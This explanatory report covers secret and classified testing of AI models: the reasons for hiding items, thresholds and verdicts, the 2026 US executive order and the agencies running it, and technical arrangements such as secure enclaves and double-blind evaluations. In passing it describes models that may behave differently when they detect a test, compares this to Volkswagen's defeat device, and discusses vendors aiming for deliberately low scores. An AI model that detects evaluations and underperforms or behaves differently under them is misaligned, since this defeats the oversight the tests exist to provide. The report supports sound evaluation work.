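# Testing AI models on classified tasks

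## What is kept secret, from whom and why

A secret evaluation is a test of an AI model in which the tester withholds the questions, the scoring or the results from both the company that built the model and the public. Armed forces have tested weapons in secret for decades, and intelligence agencies have done the same with ciphers, but secret testing of AI models is recent. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which ordered a classified process for measuring how well models can hack into computer systems.

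In a secret evaluation, the vendor is the company that built the model, and the evaluator is the body that holds the questions and runs the test. A test can be partly secret. For example, the evaluator can hide the questions but publish the scores. It can also hide the pass mark, or even the fact that a model failed, but it needs a separate reason for each thing it hides.

### How a benchmark works

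Most tests of AI models are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks (called items) with a rule for scoring the answers. A multiple-choice item has an answer key. A hacking item might have a program that checks whether the model read a protected file. For open-ended questions, experts write a rubric listing what an answer must contain to earn each mark, and a second AI model often does the marking. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to check the second model's marking against human judgement on a sample of answers.

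The evaluator also has to decide how to run the items, including how long the model may reason before it answers, whether the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests are on, and how many attempts it gets. These decisions can change the score a lot. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of task one time in five, and its attempts are independent. An evaluator who allows one attempt per task will report about 20%, while one who counts a task as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds will report about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

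Some benchmarks also have a threshold, the score at which a model is placed in a restricted or regulated category. Many have none, because they only rank models. Suppose a test has 200 items and a threshold of 60%, and a model gets 120 right. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), about 3.5 percentage points, which puts the 95% confidence interval at roughly 53% to 67%. On another 200 items of the same kind, the model could easily score below 60%. Someone who learns only that the model "met the threshold" can't tell whether it scored 60% or 95%.

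### What "classified" means

Classification is a legal status, and much confidential information doesn't have it. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), the text of Executive Order 13526, sets out the US rules. To classify information, an authorized official must find that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The level depends on the expected damage: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, which include cryptology, weapons of mass destruction, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems that bear on national security.

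To read classified material, a person needs a clearance (an agency's finding that the person is eligible), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. The need-to-know rule means that even an engineer with a Top Secret clearance may not read the items of a hacking test unless the job requires it. No one may take classified material off official premises without authorisation, and the computers that hold it must keep unauthorised people out. This usually means guarded rooms and machines with no connection to the public internet.

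Officials must mark which portions of a document are classified. If the classified part is small, they should, where practicable, move it into an addendum so that the rest can circulate. They may classify a collection of individually harmless facts if the facts together reveal something they do not reveal separately. They may not classify information to hide an error, spare an organisation embarrassment or restrain competition. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify information, they should leave it unclassified.

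### The layers of a secret test

An evaluator can hide seven things:

- the items, with their answer key
- the subject, such as breaking encryption or attacking power grids
- the method, meaning the tools, settings, number of attempts and scoring rule
- the threshold
- the score
- the verdict, which is the official conclusion and whatever restriction follows from it
- the use that the buyer has in mind for the model

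A private benchmark held by a third party is the middle ground between open and classified testing. The US standards agency, NIST, runs one called the AI Technology Evaluation, whose first three tests cover quantum dots, genomics data and video events. In the programme's road map, NIST (2026) promises to keep the test data from everyone who builds models, but to publish each model's name, the dataset, the task, the metric, the scores and their uncertainty. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency protects the data and the submitted models as "controlled unclassified information", a status for material that is sensitive but not classified.

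The classified column below follows Executive Order 14409, under which officials share assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The last column describes the strictest case, and an agency may well tell a vendor more.

| Layer | Public benchmark | Private benchmark held by a third party | Classified test | Classified test for a classified use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items and answer key | Everyone | The evaluator and whoever supplied the data | Cleared evaluators with a need to know | Cleared evaluators with a need to know |
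| Subject | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone in outline, cleared staff in detail | Cleared staff |
| Method | Everyone | Everyone in outline | Cleared evaluators | Cleared evaluators |
| Threshold, if any | Everyone | Usually everyone | Cleared officials, and others they choose to tell | Cleared officials |
| Score | Everyone | Everyone | Officials, and the vendor as they see fit | The evaluator and the agency that wants the model |
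| Verdict | Everyone | Everyone | Officials and usually the vendor, the public only if someone announces it | The agency, and the vendor in part |
| Intended use | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone, since the model is for general release | The agency, and cleared vendor staff with a need to know |

### Three reasons for secrecy

Some test items are kept secret because reading them could help someone cause harm. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety built the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas, while o3, an OpenAI model since superseded, scored 43.8%. Since the experts missed most of the answers even with internet access, the answer key contains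 help that is hard to find elsewhere, and some people who want that help are dangerous. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists several biology benchmarks that the organisation keeps private, including a Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, and says they target abilities that matter for real-world misuse. Hacking tests raise the same worry. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that detailed offensive benchmarks could help attackers evaluate or improve their own systems.

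Items can also give away what a government knows or can do, and encryption is the clearest current case. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. If the NSA wrote an item asking a model to break a particular cipher, anyone who read the item would learn that the agency thinks an attack on that cipher is worth testing for, and anyone who read the answer key might learn that the agency already has such an attack.

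The remaining reason is that people can game a test they know in advance. For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the full pollution controls on only while the test lasted. According to the regulators' notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, which "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September 2015. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports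 that the agency then wrote to manufacturers that it was adding checks for such software.

A vendor that knows the items of an AI benchmark can simply train the model on the answers. This can also happen by accident, when items leak into training data (contamination). Secrecy is less effective against a closer parallel to the Volkswagen case. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model may behave differently when something in its input suggests a test. No engineer has to program this behavior. Hiding the items from the vendor prevents training on them, but the model necessarily sees them during the test and can still recognize it as a test unless the evaluator also makes the items look like ordinary work.

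### How far each reason reaches

All three reasons can apply to the items, though seldom to every item in a test. A routine programming puzzle wouldn't teach an attacker anything or reveal anything about the NSA. It needs to be hidden only to prevent gaming, and an ordinary private benchmark is enough for that, as NIST's programme illustrates.

Whether the subject of a test needs to be secret depends largely on how specifically it is described. The executive order makes public that the test concerns cyber capabilities, which does no obvious harm. But a complete list of the systems and ciphers tested might reveal what the government fears or hopes to exploit, even if each entry looked harmless by itself. The rule on collections of harmless facts exists for such cases. The risk of gaming is a weaker reason to keep the subject secret, because a vendor that trains its model to be good at the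 whole subject has given it the ability the test is meant to detect.

Volkswagen exploited the test method, so the gaming argument is a strong reason to keep methods secret. An evaluator who uses an intelligence agency's own hacking tools also has the second reason. But neither reason seems to justify keeping the whole method secret. It's hard to see what an adversary gains from knowing that each model gets ten attempts, and anyone interpreting a score needs to know that.

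Whether to keep the threshold secret is more contested. A number alone doesn't help anyone build a weapon, so the first reason doesn't apply. The second applies only if the threshold describes a specific feat, such as breaking a named cipher within a day. The serious argument for secrecy is gaming, though in the opposite direction from Volkswagen's. A vendor that wants to avoid restrictions would like its model to score *low*, and a published threshold shows how low is low enough. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, concedes a version of this for thresholds based on computing power, which developers can structure their training to stay under, but she still wants operational thresholds published. She points out that export-control rules have for decades given public cut-offs, such as bit lengths for encryption, while the government's assessment methods stayed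 classified. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had served in the Trump White House, is quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* as objecting that most staff at AI companies have no clearance, so if the threshold is classified, researchers won't know whether the model they are training is subject to review. On balance, the case for hiding the threshold looks much weaker than the case for hiding the items, because an evaluator can deal with deliberate underperformance by hiding the items and parts of the method, and vendors need to know the threshold to plan for it.

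Scores are easier to disclose. Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's whom Mowshowitz also quotes, notes that AI companies routinely publish results on biological and cyber risk without disclosing what is in the benchmark. He suggests that the NSA build its own confidential test and let anyone submit a model to it. An overall percentage reveals very little about the unseen test items. A breakdown by target could reveal more, and a vendor that receives a new score after every small change to its model can tune the model to the test. These are reasons to withhold detailed results and limit repeat testing.

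Hardly any of this applies to the verdict. Disclosing that the government asked for a delay reveals no dangerous knowledge and helps nobody cheat. The best argument for silence is probably that naming a model as an exceptional code-breaker tells thieves which one to steal. That might justify waiting until the vendor has secured the model, but not permanent silence. Officials do hide verdicts, though. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and finds it "not entirely clear" why it keeps this quiet. Participation is also partly hidden. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies take part. De Mooy would classify specific technical findings but keep a review's existence, length and outcome public. Mowshowitz similarly accepts confidential test contents,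 but considers it a lot more dangerous, for little gain, to hide the test's overall structure and results.

The intended use of a model can be secret even when every item in the test is harmless. If an agency wants a model for planning a military operation or sorting intercepted messages, disclosing that use can reveal its plans and methods, so the second reason applies in full.

Even justified secrecy has drawbacks, the most obvious being the loss of outside checks. Regulators found Volkswagen's software only after independent analysis, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that in the classified US process, the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside party equipped to catch errors. Vendors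 can't fix a failure that the evaluator won't describe. Campus Technology notes that customers will not know which tests a model took, what counted as passing, or how it compares with another model.

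## How the US government tests frontier models in secret

President Biden ordered classified testing of AI models in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), which officials also call NSM-25. He signed it on 24 October 2024, about nineteen months before Executive Order 14409. President Trump has since rescinded the memorandum, so the current programme rests on other documents, some of them unpublished. The rest of what is known comes from officials' remarks and from press reports with unnamed sources, which deserve less weight.

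### The 2024 memorandum and the TRAINS taskforce

Biden divided the work between agencies. The AI Safety Institute, a unit of NIST, would lead voluntary, unclassified tests of new models before their release, covering hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models acting on their own. Other agencies would run classified tests. The NSA had 120 days to develop "rapid systematic classified testing" of how far a misused model could speed up cyberattacks. The Department of Energy, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, had the same deadline to start such testing for nuclear and radiological risks.

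The nuclear instructions were the most detailed. The department was to set up facilities for both classified and unclassified tests, including tests that used restricted data, the legal category that covers nuclear weapon design. It was to write and regularly update automated tests, and give human experts an interface for probing models. It also had to prepare the technical and legal tools to move a company's model into those facilities quickly and securely. It would test models as the company supplied them and, where appropriate, after further training to bring out more ability. It had to finish its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model at the right classification level. For chemical and biological risks, Biden asked only for a roadmap and a pilot project, with safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development.

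He also required any agency that tested a model to send its results to the institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If an agency concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer and pass on any recommended fixes. He set no threshold and defined no special category of model.

A month later, on 20 November 2024, the institute set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members were the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Together they were to develop new tests and run exercises in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. In June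 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The taskforce continued, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

### What is left after NSPM-11

Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, on 5 June 2026, three days after he signed the executive order. Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". This ended its mandate for nuclear testing and the duty to send results to the institute within 30 days. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls NSM-25 outdated and says it "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". In NSPM-11, Trump complains that earlier administrations slowed adoption with bureaucracy and made the military dependent on single vendors.

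The new memorandum deals mostly with putting AI to use and less with testing it. The NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI systems used in national security. Two White House officials would review the methods before any publication. A plan for computing facilities, due within 90 days, should include an "AI test range" for national security uses, if the money is available. A classified annex was due at the same time.

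The public text of NSPM-11 contains no order to test models for nuclear, chemical or biological risks. The annex might contain one. The Energy Department could also continue testing on its own authority, since tests that a laboratory has already built still exist after an instruction is rescinded.

The status of TRAINS is less clear because NSPM-11 doesn't mention it. When NIST announced the taskforce in 2024, it said TRAINS put the approach of Biden's memorandum into practice, so one could argue that the taskforce falls under "associated guidance". But a taskforce isn't guidance in the ordinary sense, and NIST still described TRAINS as active in May 2026, a month before NSPM-11. The taskforce probably survives, though no public document confirms this or rules it out.

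### CAISI's agreements with the companies

CAISI gets access to models through agreements with five developers. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, and a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called them "ongoing" under updated terms.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that let the government evaluate models before and after public release and that support testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through TRAINS.

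Developers also "frequently" hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed. In a hacking test, a model that refuses to write attack code fails the item even if it could have written the code, so its score reflects its willingness to help more than its ability. With the safeguards off, evaluators can see what someone who stole the model, or a skilled jailbreaker (someone who talks a model out of its refusals), might get from it.

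By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST doesn't say how many were classified. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about the testing and didn't cover all frontier companies. The new agreements cover more companies.

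### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The executive order came a month later and put other agencies in charge. An earlier draft would have given them 90 days to test each new model. CyberScoop reported in May that Trump had postponed the signing hours before the White House was due to announce it. The version he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

Section 3 of the order sets up the testing programme. The text published by the White House assigns the work jointly to the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. They had 60 days, until 1 August, and had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST. The order does not name CAISI, which was already doing this kind of work.

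Clause (a) requires the agencies to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Only hacking ability counts, so a model that could help someone grow a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The clause expressly makes the benchmarking process classified, but not the threshold.

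The same clause leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who has to consult others in the Defense Department, the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA and others. NIST isn't on this second list. Read literally, "such a determination" means the choice of threshold, and the order doesn't say who decides whether a particular model has reached it. DiMolfetta and the Federation of American Scientists both take the director to make that decision too, which is probably how it works in practice.

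The agencies are to share "such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order does not specify who decides what is appropriate, or whether an assessment means a score, a list of failed tasks or just a yes or no. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office reads the clause as leaving the decision on sharing to the NSA's director. On any reading, the clause gives a vendor no firm right to see its own result.

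**Clause (b)** requires the agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model "under development" qualifies as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get early access to the model.

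In the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. The public may have to wait longer. The order sets 30 days as the maximum and has no minimum. It doesn't set out what happens if the government dislikes what it finds. The access must come with protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insiders who might leak or steal the model.

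Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The limit applies only to section 3, so the government keeps whatever powers it has under other laws, such as the export controls at issue in the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under section 5, the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a company can't rely on the order to challenge a designation it thinks is wrong.

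In the order's opening section, Trump says he wants to avoid stifling innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", but that advanced AI also raises "new national security considerations" that agencies have to handle together. The early access is meant to help defenders, such as the operators of power grids and banks, who can use a powerful hacking model to find and fix their own weaknesses before everyone else gets it. For the same reason, Trump asks CISA in section 2 to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark.

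### The gaps that Congress's researchers found

The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, pointed out in an analysis published on 9 July that the order doesn't define "covered frontier model". The agencies' threshold has presumably given officials a definition since then, but people who aren't allowed to see the threshold still don't have one.

Money and staff are another problem, because the order relies on existing appropriations. The researchers found it unclear what resources the benchmarking would get or which organisation should do which part of the technical work. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) is harsher, arguing that the administration's "gutting of agencies" and contradictory impulses on regulation undermine trust in its ability to oversee AI risks at all.

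The Congressional Research Service's more basic worry is that a voluntary programme misses any developer that declines to join, and can miss dangerous models if the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. Thirty days is not long to study an unfamiliar model, especially if the evaluators need part of that time to get it running on secure machines. If the programme succeeds, the government would hold sensitive details about every leading model, making it an attractive target for spies. Companies that take part may also face more probing questions about their training data and model design. The researchers suggest that Congress consider whether to require some testing before release.

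### What officials have said

On Monday 3 August a White House official said that the framework had been "complete by the deadline". The official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems.

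The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) adds that the benchmarks and the threshold are classified. The framework is unclassified, but the White House won't publish it. A White House official explained that being unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official spoke for the White House but isn't named, so the statement is stronger evidence than a leak but weaker than a document.

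It's also a weak reason, since nobody seems to have found that publishing the framework would damage national security. The framework presumably explains how to approach the government, how access works and what protections a company gets, which is what a developer who wasn't invited to the meetings would most want to know.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework, and the administration says it is talking to "many more" companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement reached after a records lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

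The clearest statement from a named official came on 27 August, when Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an intelligence conference, "We want access to all the models." DiMolfetta notes that "access" could mean several things. The NSA could use a model through the company's own service, run a copy on government machines, or get one for security testing. People have taken the remark to be about testing, but Kosiba may have been talking at least as much about NSPM-11's instruction that intelligence agencies get the best commercial models to their staff "without delay".

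If so, the NSA has two roles that are in tension. It is a customer that wants the strongest models early, and its director sets the threshold for early access. This doesn't show that the threshold is too low, but outsiders can't check because the number is classified. Kosiba didn't say whether any company had given the agency an unreleased model, and DiMolfetta noted that Kosiba's remarks didn't establish that the voluntary programme was fully operational.

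In October Trump announced a new body to coordinate AI policy, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. He also made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI czar. Clayton now coordinates AI policy and, as intelligence director, also oversees the NSA, the agency at the centre of the secret tests.

### What only the press has reported

In the first important leak, Amrith Ramkumar reported in *The Wall Street Journal* on 9 June 2026, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause publication of its findings on AI models while the government put the executive order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the article. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among the officials who gave the instruction. The reported motive was growing concern that people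 could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. Some officials reportedly complained that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, saying only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about the report. The public would lose useful information, because CAISI had been publishing comparisons of Chinese and American models. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, had appeared on 1 May.

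CAISI has since moved closer to the White House. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026), a Taiwanese report that cites a Commerce Department spokesperson. By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the science adviser. An unnamed White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press story that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

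The press is also the main source on the programme's limits. DiMolfetta reports, without giving a source, that in August the White House told major developers the programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The exclusion is odd on safety grounds, because testing before release is more valuable for open-weight models. A company can withdraw a closed model or tighten its safeguards after release, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The White House may have excluded open-weight models because the framework depends on giving trusted partners a head start, which would be hard to organise for developers who release their models to everyone at once. Agencies can still test open models after release, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's.

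Press reports also suggest that the government's influence goes beyond what the order describes. In June, Semafor reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government approved, and called the new reviews "nominally voluntary". On 6 December, VandeHei wrote in Axios that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approved of how the government and the companies were handling the encryption problem.

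That is the most serious claim anyone has made about the programme, but it has little support. VandeHei names no source for the rejections and doesn't identify the models or say how many there were. Some of the surrounding story is on the record. OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and Clayton publicly praised their cooperation. Neither statement, as VandeHei describes them, mentions a rejected model.

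It also isn't clear what "rejected" means, since section 3 gives nobody the power to reject a model. The administration may have used another legal power, such as export controls. Companies may have held models back at its request, since few would want a fight with a government that is also a large customer. Or officials may only have declined to buy a model for their own use.

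## Running the test when both the model and the questions are secret

The model and the test items have to be on the same computer to run a test, and whoever controls that computer can usually read both. Vendors rarely hand over a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the vendor. Evaluators don't want to hand over their items either. With an open-weight model, the evaluator can download a copy and test it in private. With a closed model, one side has traditionally had to take a risk. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe this from Google's side as a choice between the outside testers giving up their prompts and the company giving up its weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on the same project,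 know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights just to keep a benchmark uncontaminated.

The vendor also has to agree to the test, whatever technical arrangements are available. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

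### Querying the vendor's servers

The easiest way to test a closed model is to use it as a customer would. The evaluator sends each item over the internet to the vendor's servers and marks the model's answer on its own machines. This keeps the weights with the vendor and the answer key with the evaluator. It requires no special hardware and costs what the vendor charges for ordinary use.

Sending the test items to the vendor's server exposes them to the vendor. Encryption protects them in transit, but the server has to decrypt each item before the model can read it. If the server keeps logs, an engineer who finds a hundred questions about power-grid controllers from one account will have a good idea of what the test covers. The logs will also contain the model's answers, and in a hacking test a successful attempt is about as useful as the answer key.

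Evaluators usually rely on a contract in which the vendor promises not to log the traffic ("zero logging") or train on it. Isaac and colleagues say that such promises have long kept outside testers' prompts confidential. Trask and colleagues object that the evaluator has to trust the vendor, and that even an honest vendor could accidentally include test questions in later training data, which would inflate later models' scores. They don't give an example of a zero-logging agreement that failed, and many of them work for Google or OpenMined, which built the alternative they recommend. Still, an evaluator has no practical way to check that the vendor kept no log.

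The evaluator can't check which model is answering. A vendor that recognises the evaluator's account could send the questions to a different version of the model. Classified questions can't be sent to ordinary commercial servers anyway.

### Installing the model on a classified network

Another option is to bring the model to the questions. The vendor supplies an encrypted copy of the weights, engineers install it in a guarded data centre with no internet connection, and cleared evaluators run the test there. The vendor doesn't see the questions or the answers, but it has to trust the government, and any contractor that runs the data centre, to protect the weights from theft.

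Running these tests takes scarce hardware. *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a May 2026 New York Times article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that a chip shortage had made it harder for the CIA, the NSA and other agencies to test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified networks. Those versions needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which require a lot of electricity and liquid cooling. The White House approved a secret $9 billion request, partly to build facilities for such chips. Congress still had to approve the money, so the administration redirected $800 million to get computing capacity sooner.

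Even with the money, the agencies faced a long wait. Classified data centres are physically separate from ordinary ones and have stricter security, so cloud companies can't quickly convert their existing buildings. Agencies could do some of the work on unclassified networks, but former intelligence officials warned that this risked exposing secrets. Also, OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon didn't cover the NSA. The NSA did have Anthropic's Mythos, which could also run on the previous generation of chips, though less efficiently.

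The officials behind this account are unnamed, and the White House refused to discuss the shortage. The agencies want the chips mainly for everyday intelligence work, so the $9 billion isn't the price of testing. A test needs far fewer chips than a service for thousands of analysts, but they must be able to run the model, and an evaluator with at most 30 days of access can't wait for a new data centre. The evaluator might have to test an older or compressed version, which could be less capable. The installed copy may also lack the commercial product's web search, tools and filters, so a score shows what the weights can do in the evaluator's set-up and may be a weaker guide to what customers will get.

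### NIST's tests on data that vendors never see

NIST has used an unclassified version of this arrangement for years to test face-recognition software. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother and Ngan, 2017) sets out the rules. A developer sends NIST compiled code, which a computer can run but people can't easily read, and keeps the source code. NIST runs the program on its own machines, using photographs the developer doesn't see. The program may not exchange data with any outside file, server or process, and its output may not depend on what it has processed before. If NIST catches a violation, it can stop testing all of that developer's programs and say why in its published reports.

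The developer gets some protection as well. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021), the developer encrypts and signs its program before sending it, and NIST promises to guard it as a business secret and use it only for the test. According to NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), developers first run their software through a validation package, so that NIST can catch installation errors by checking that its own machines produce the same output. NIST publishes the results under the developer's name. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a developer can submit only one program every four months in most of the current tests, which makes it harder to tune a program to the hidden photographs.

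The system has worked at a large scale. For a 2019 study of accuracy differences between demographic groups, NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million images. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* shows that new developers were still joining in 2026. But face-recognition programs are small. The 2017 rules allowed about one second on a single processor core to extract a face's features from a photograph. Frontier models need far more hardware, and their developers have more to lose if a copy leaks.

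The AI Technology Evaluation, NIST's private benchmark for AI models, takes the same approach. NIST announced the programme on 27 July and said that outside organisations supply the unpublished data (NIST, 2026). The first three tests all ask a model to interpret images, and they range from 641 to 10,000 trials, according to NIST's *AITE Overview*. At launch, the only model listed was an unnamed open-source example, so the programme has not yet shown that the developer of a leading closed model will hand over a copy. NIST also warns against expecting results on these few tasks to carry over to new ones.

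### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is meant to let both sides keep their secrets. It is a sealed part of a processor that runs a program without showing the program's data to the machine's owner. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so the owner can't read the memory even by copying it. The chip creates a temporary encryption key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops.

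Encryption isn't enough by itself, because the program inside the enclave might simply send the items to the vendor. Both sides therefore need to know exactly which program is running. Attestation provides signed proof of this. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file. Any change to the file changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same one. Trask and colleagues describe the process roughly as follows:

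1. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key. It also publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's signatures.
2. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next layer before passing control to it.
3. The chip signs a report containing these hashes, a public encryption key for the session, and a random number supplied by whoever is checking. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new.
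4. The vendor and the evaluator each compare the hashes with those of the software they have approved. If everything matches, they encrypt their secrets for that session and send them in.

A matching hash is only reassuring if people know what the software does. Ideally, anyone can read the source code, build the program themselves and get the same hash.

In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for working with data its owners can't share, piloted this approach. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot. Each side published a mock version of its asset, with made-up contents in the right format, which a researcher could use to write the test code. Both sides then read and approved the code. An enclave with an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, received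 the assets over encrypted links, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

The test used public stand-ins for those assets. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, replaced Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced the institute's items. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the assets, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, so people spent most of the time agreeing what to run. With a real hacking test and a real frontier model, the lawyers and security staff would presumably need much longer.

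In Google DeepMind's 2026 trial, both the model weights and the test prompts were real secrets. AVERI, a nonprofit that audits AI systems, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts. The testers couldn't see the weights, and according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

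Google also wanted to keep some of its code secret, but trust in the test depends on reading the code. The team's solution lets a vendor black out parts of its program while software checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. These functions do things like adding two arrays of numbers, and none can send data out. But Gemini's code relied on proprietary functions that the team judged too hard to replace for this project, so AVERI knowingly accepted a set-up in which it couldn't inspect everything.

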